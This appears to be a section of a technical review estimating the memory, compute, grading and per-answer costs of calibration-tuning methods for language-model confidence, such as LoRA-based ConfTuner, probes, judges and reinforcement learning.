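Calibration tuning requires resources to produce and grade training answers, train the model, store the result, and compute a confidence for each new answer. LoRA greatly reduces the memory needed for training and the space needed to store the result. The other requirements depend mostly on choices unrelated to LoRA, such as how many answers to sample and how many times to train on each one.

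### Parameters and memory

An adapter of rank $r$ on a matrix with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs has $r(k+d)$ trainable parameters. ConfTuner puts rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The query matrix has 4,096 outputs, but the value matrix has only 1,024, because each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. The total is

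$$32 \times 8 \times \left[(4096 + 4096) + (4096 + 1024)\right] = 3{,}407{,}872,$$

or about 0.04% of the model's 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 7 MB, while the model takes up 16 GB.

LoRA also saves a lot of training memory. Full fine-tuning stores a gradient for every parameter, and the usual optimiser, AdamW, also keeps two running averages per parameter. In a common set-up, the weights and gradients take two bytes each, while the two averages and a more precise copy of the weights take four bytes each, for a total of 16 bytes per parameter. LoRA needs those 16 bytes only for the adapter parameters, and the frozen model can be stored at one byte per parameter, as in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments.

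| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on an 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | none | 8 GB |
| Trained weights | 16 GB | 7 MB |
| Gradients | 16 GB | 7 MB |
| Precise copy of trained weights | 32 GB | 14 MB |
| AdamW's running averages | 64 GB | 27 MB |
| Total | 128 GB | about 8.1 GB |

Both totals leave out the activations that training keeps from each forward pass. These grow with the batch size and the length of the text, and LoRA reduces them much less than it reduces the memory counted in the totals. Even so, LoRA training can fit on one 48 GB card, whereas full fine-tuning needs at least three before counting activations.

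Adapting only the query and value matrices saves very little memory. Rank-8 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices would have 21 million parameters and add less than 0.3 GB to the table's total. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, reports that the choice of matrices matters more than the number of parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices learned better than rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices, although both sets had about 0.25 billion parameters. The experiments measured training loss and maths scores, so it's uncertain whether confidence training would also benefit, though it would cost little to test.

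### Why computation falls by only a third

Training 0.04% of the parameters still takes about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines derived this by counting multiplications for one $N \times N$ weight matrix and one token. Full fine-tuning has three steps:

1. Multiply the input by the matrix to get the output ($N^2$ multiplications).
2. Work backwards from the error at the output to the error at the input ($N^2$).
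3. Compute the gradient for the matrix itself ($N^2$).

LoRA skips only the third step. It still needs the first to produce an output and the second to carry the error back to adapters in earlier layers. The two small matrices add $6Nr$ multiplications, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}.$$

For $N = 4096$ and $r = 8$, this is 67.1%. The count leaves out the attention computation between tokens, which can be large for long texts.

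Two design choices change this figure. SECL, which distils P(True) into stated confidence, puts adapters only in the last four to eight layers, so the backward pass can stop there. With eight of 32 layers adapted, training takes about 42% of the computation of full fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues' regulariser increases the computation because it compares the tuned model with the original. Unless the original's probabilities have been saved, this requires a second forward pass with the adapter switched off, which cancels the saving over full fine-tuning.

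Training a probe on a frozen model takes much less compute than LoRA tuning because it needs one forward pass per graded answer and no backward pass through the language model. For a model of width 4,096, the last-layer activations at one position take up 8 kB, so 20,000 answers need about 160 MB. The probe can then train on the saved activations repeatedly without another run of the language model.

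### Reported training times

Reported training times differ by a factor of at least 90, even between two methods that both use LoRA at rank 8. Kapoor and colleagues report that each run took "1-3 GPU days with 4 NVIDIA RTX8000 (48GB) GPUs", which could mean one to three GPU-days in total (6 to 18 hours on four cards) or one to three days on all four. Li and colleagues timed ConfTuner and their own retrained versions of LACIE and SaySelf on four A40 cards.

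| Method | Time | GPU-hours | Questions | Answers sampled per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | see above | 24–72 or 96–288 | about 20,000 | 1 |
| ConfTuner | 4 minutes | 0.27 | 2,000 | 1 |
| LACIE | 26 minutes | 1.7 | 10,000 | 10 |
| SaySelf | 120 minutes | 8 | 90,000 | 100 |

(An appendix to the ConfTuner paper mentions six A40s instead of four, which would raise ConfTuner's figure to 0.4 GPU-hours.)

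Most of the gap in GPU time between the first two rows comes from how many times an example passes through the model. Kapoor and colleagues' training made 320,000 example passes, 80 times as many as ConfTuner's 4,000 for Llama. ConfTuner went through its 2,000 examples twice for Llama, in 250 steps, and three times for Qwen. GPU time differs by a factor of 90 to 270 on the first reading of "GPU days", and 360 to 1,080 on the second. The older cards, the 8-bit weights, the regulariser's extra pass and the use of a 13-billion-parameter model in some runs plausibly explain the rest.

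The two methods have not been compared on the same questions with the same grading, so it is unclear what the extra passes achieve. Many may be unnecessary, since Xiao and colleagues got a low ECE with 1/32 as many.

Larger batches spread over more GPUs can shorten training, but LoRA may tolerate them less well than full fine-tuning does. In a Thinking Machines test on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and raising the rank didn't help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank during training. ConfTuner used batches of 16 to 24 and Kapoor and colleagues used batches of 32, which are in this safer range.

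### Producing and grading answers

The times for LACIE and SaySelf leave out much of the work. Li and colleagues reused SaySelf's published training set, so the 120 minutes for SaySelf don't include sampling the 9 million answers used to build that set. Generating an answer takes one forward pass per token, while LoRA training takes the equivalent of two. Ignoring the prompt, sampling 100 answers to a question therefore takes about as much computation as training on 50 answers of the same length. Sampling can take longer than this suggests, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can train on a whole text at once.

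Several methods build their training data by sampling many answers to each question:

| Method | Questions | Answers per question | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACIE | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| CalibSFT | about 37,000 | 50 | 1.8 million |
| SaySelf | 90,000 | 100 | 9 million |
| EliCal, largest version | over 560,000 | 20 | over 11 million |

Using agreement among samples as the target also requires deciding which answers agree. Matching the text may be enough for short answers, but free-form answers usually need another model to compare meanings. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for 100. Counting only how many of ten samples agree with the main answer takes ten comparisons.

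Methods that train on one graded answer per question need far fewer answers. Generating Kapoor and colleagues' 20,000 answers takes about as much computation as 10,000 training passes, a small fraction of the 320,000 passes they then made. Grading the answers is then the main expense.

An answer key makes grading almost free for multiple choice and numerical problems, but open-ended answers need a person or a strong model to grade them. Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner on HotpotQA and used GPT-4o to grade the answers, which required about 2,000 grades. If a human expert takes two minutes per answer, 1,000 grades take 33 hours and 20,000 take 667 hours. In specialist fields, expert grading could easily cost more than all the computing.

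Cheap graders make mistakes, and some of these are easier to repair than others. Suppose a grader gives the wrong mark to a share $e$ of both right and wrong answers, at random. Among answers with a true chance $p$ of being right, the share marked right is

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With $e = 0.1$, a model that learns these grades perfectly will give 0.86 to answers that are 95% likely to be right, and 0.34 to answers that are 30% likely. The ranking is unchanged, and a small set of carefully graded answers could correct the values. Errors that depend on the subject are worse because they can change the ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading was much less accurate in some subjects than in others, so real graders probably make both kinds of error.

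A few thousand grades seem to be enough for most purposes. Kapoor and colleagues needed only about 1,000 to beat the simpler baselines. Li and colleagues trained ConfTuner on 500 to 10,000 examples, and it already did well with 2,000. Any correction applied after training needs additional grades, although a single temperature probably needs far fewer than the 2,000 Kapoor and colleagues held out.

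EliCal's extra sampling is worthwhile when only 1,000 grades are available, computing is cheap and experts are expensive. It adds little benefit once there are hundreds of thousands of grades.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs new answers throughout training, because the model changes as it learns. Finlay and colleagues trained CALIBER for 500 steps with a batch size of 2,048 and 32 sampled responses per problem. They don't say whether the batch size counts responses or problems. If it counts responses, each step used 64 problems, and the run produced about 1 million responses to 32,000 problems. That is close to one pass through their 30,000 training problems, so this reading is more likely. If it counts problems, the run produced about 33 million responses.

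Each response could be up to 16,384 tokens long, since the models reason before answering. Even at an average of 1,000 tokens, a million responses would total a billion tokens to generate and then train on. ConfTuner's 4,000 passes over texts of a few hundred tokens process roughly a million tokens.

The million or so grades needed only 30,000 reference answers. The problems had numerical answers, so simple automatic checks could mark most responses, with a language model as a fallback.

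The description of CALIBER doesn't mention LoRA, but LoRA could probably handle this kind of training. In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments on maths problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each response earns a single reward, which carries about one bit of information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 responses each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. LoRA would reduce the memory needed for training, but the model would still have to generate just as many responses.

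Reinforcement learning also improves the answers, so only part of the run's compute should be attributed to calibration. The 30B model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.7% with CALIBER, and to 83.3% when only right answers were rewarded. A developer who is already training a model this way can add a confidence reward using existing grades and a few more tokens per response. Someone who wants only calibrated confidence would also spend a lot of compute on improving the answers.

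### Cost per answer

A method that is cheap to train can still be expensive to use. Suppose a question has 100 tokens and the answer has 200, so answering it means processing 300 tokens. Reading a token and writing one take about the same amount of computation. The table shows roughly how much each source of confidence adds:

| Source of confidence | Extra tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answering model | 0 | almost none |
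| Stated confidence | 5 | 2% |
| P(True) from the answering model | 20 | 7% |
| Separate judge of the same size | 320 | 107% |
| Agreement with ten more samples | 2,000 | 667% |
| Ten sampled adapters, each writing an answer | 2,700 | 900% |

Getting P(True) from the answering model takes little compute because the model can reuse its stored computations for the question and answer and only has to process the short query. A judge with adapters in every layer has to process the whole text again, because the adapters change those computations.

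The judge adds less than 107% to the response time, though, because it reads all 320 tokens in one parallel pass, whereas writing the answer took 200 sequential passes. It also doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory. Thinking Machines point out that a single server can hold many adapters and apply different ones to different requests in the same batch. A smaller judge, such as the 8B model that Xiao and colleagues trained on a 32B model's answers, would use even less compute.

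Li and colleagues measured a similar gap for sampling. On a single A40 GPU, ConfTuner, LACIE and SaySelf took about one minute to answer the test questions with stated confidence, compared with ten minutes for a baseline that used three prompts, each asking for several possible answers with confidences.

Tuning can also make answers longer. After tuning, Jang and colleagues' Llama model wrote GSM8K solutions that were 27% longer, and the added length took far more compute than writing the confidence.

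For multiple-choice questions, Bayesian adapters don't have to generate whole answers, but averaging $M$ samples still takes $M$ passes over the question instead of one. In Rahmati and colleagues' tests, BLoB had an average ECE of 13.1% when using its average weights. Fitting a temperature lowered this to 7.9%, and averaging ten samples instead lowered it to 6.0%. The temperature therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction from sampling with a tenth of the passes. Using both lowered ECE to 4.9%.

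Training saves computation in the long run if it replaces repeated sampling. With the text lengths above, ConfTuner's training takes about as much computation as processing 3 million tokens, including the answers it learns from. It saves about 2,000 tokens per question compared with drawing ten extra samples, so the savings equal the computation used in training after about 1,500 questions. Kapoor and colleagues' training takes the equivalent of about 313 million tokens, and their judge saves about 1,680 tokens per question, so the same point comes after about 190,000 questions. Neither estimate includes grading answers, which agreement among samples doesn't require.

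### Which methods need the weights

Limited access to a model can rule out a method, whatever its cost. ConfTuner's loss uses the model's logits, and probes need its activations. A separate judge needs only the text of the answers, so it can assess a closed model as long as the judge's own weights are available. The method used by Steyvers and colleagues needs only example texts with a confidence written in, so they were able to train GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service without access to its weights.

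The table brings these costs together. "Grades" are marks on the model's own answers. Bayesian adapters learn from the task's correct answers instead.

| Method | Training cost | Labels | Cost per answer | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned stated confidence | None | None | A few tokens | Not needed |
| Untuned P(True) with temperature scaling | One number to fit | A small graded set | One short query | Token probabilities |
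| Agreement among ten samples | None | None | Ten generations and comparisons | Not needed |
| Probe | One forward pass per graded answer, plus a small classifier | Often thousands of grades | Almost nothing | Activations |
| Separate LoRA judge (Kapoor and colleagues) | 320,000 example passes, at least 24 GPU-hours | 1,000 to 20,000 grades | One extra pass over the question and answer | Judge only |
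| ConfTuner | 4,000 example passes, about 0.3 GPU-hours | 2,000 grades | A few tokens | Needed |
| Agreement-based targets (Steyvers and colleagues) | Ten samples per question, plus fine-tuning | Answer key for the training questions | A few tokens | Fine-tuning service is enough |
| Reinforcement learning (CALIBER) | Probably about 1 million long responses | 30,000 reference answers | Two short confidences | Needed |
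| Bayesian adapters (C-LoRA) | 6,000 to 8,000 example passes | About 500 to 4,000 correct answers, plus a validation set | Ten passes, or one with the average weights | Needed |
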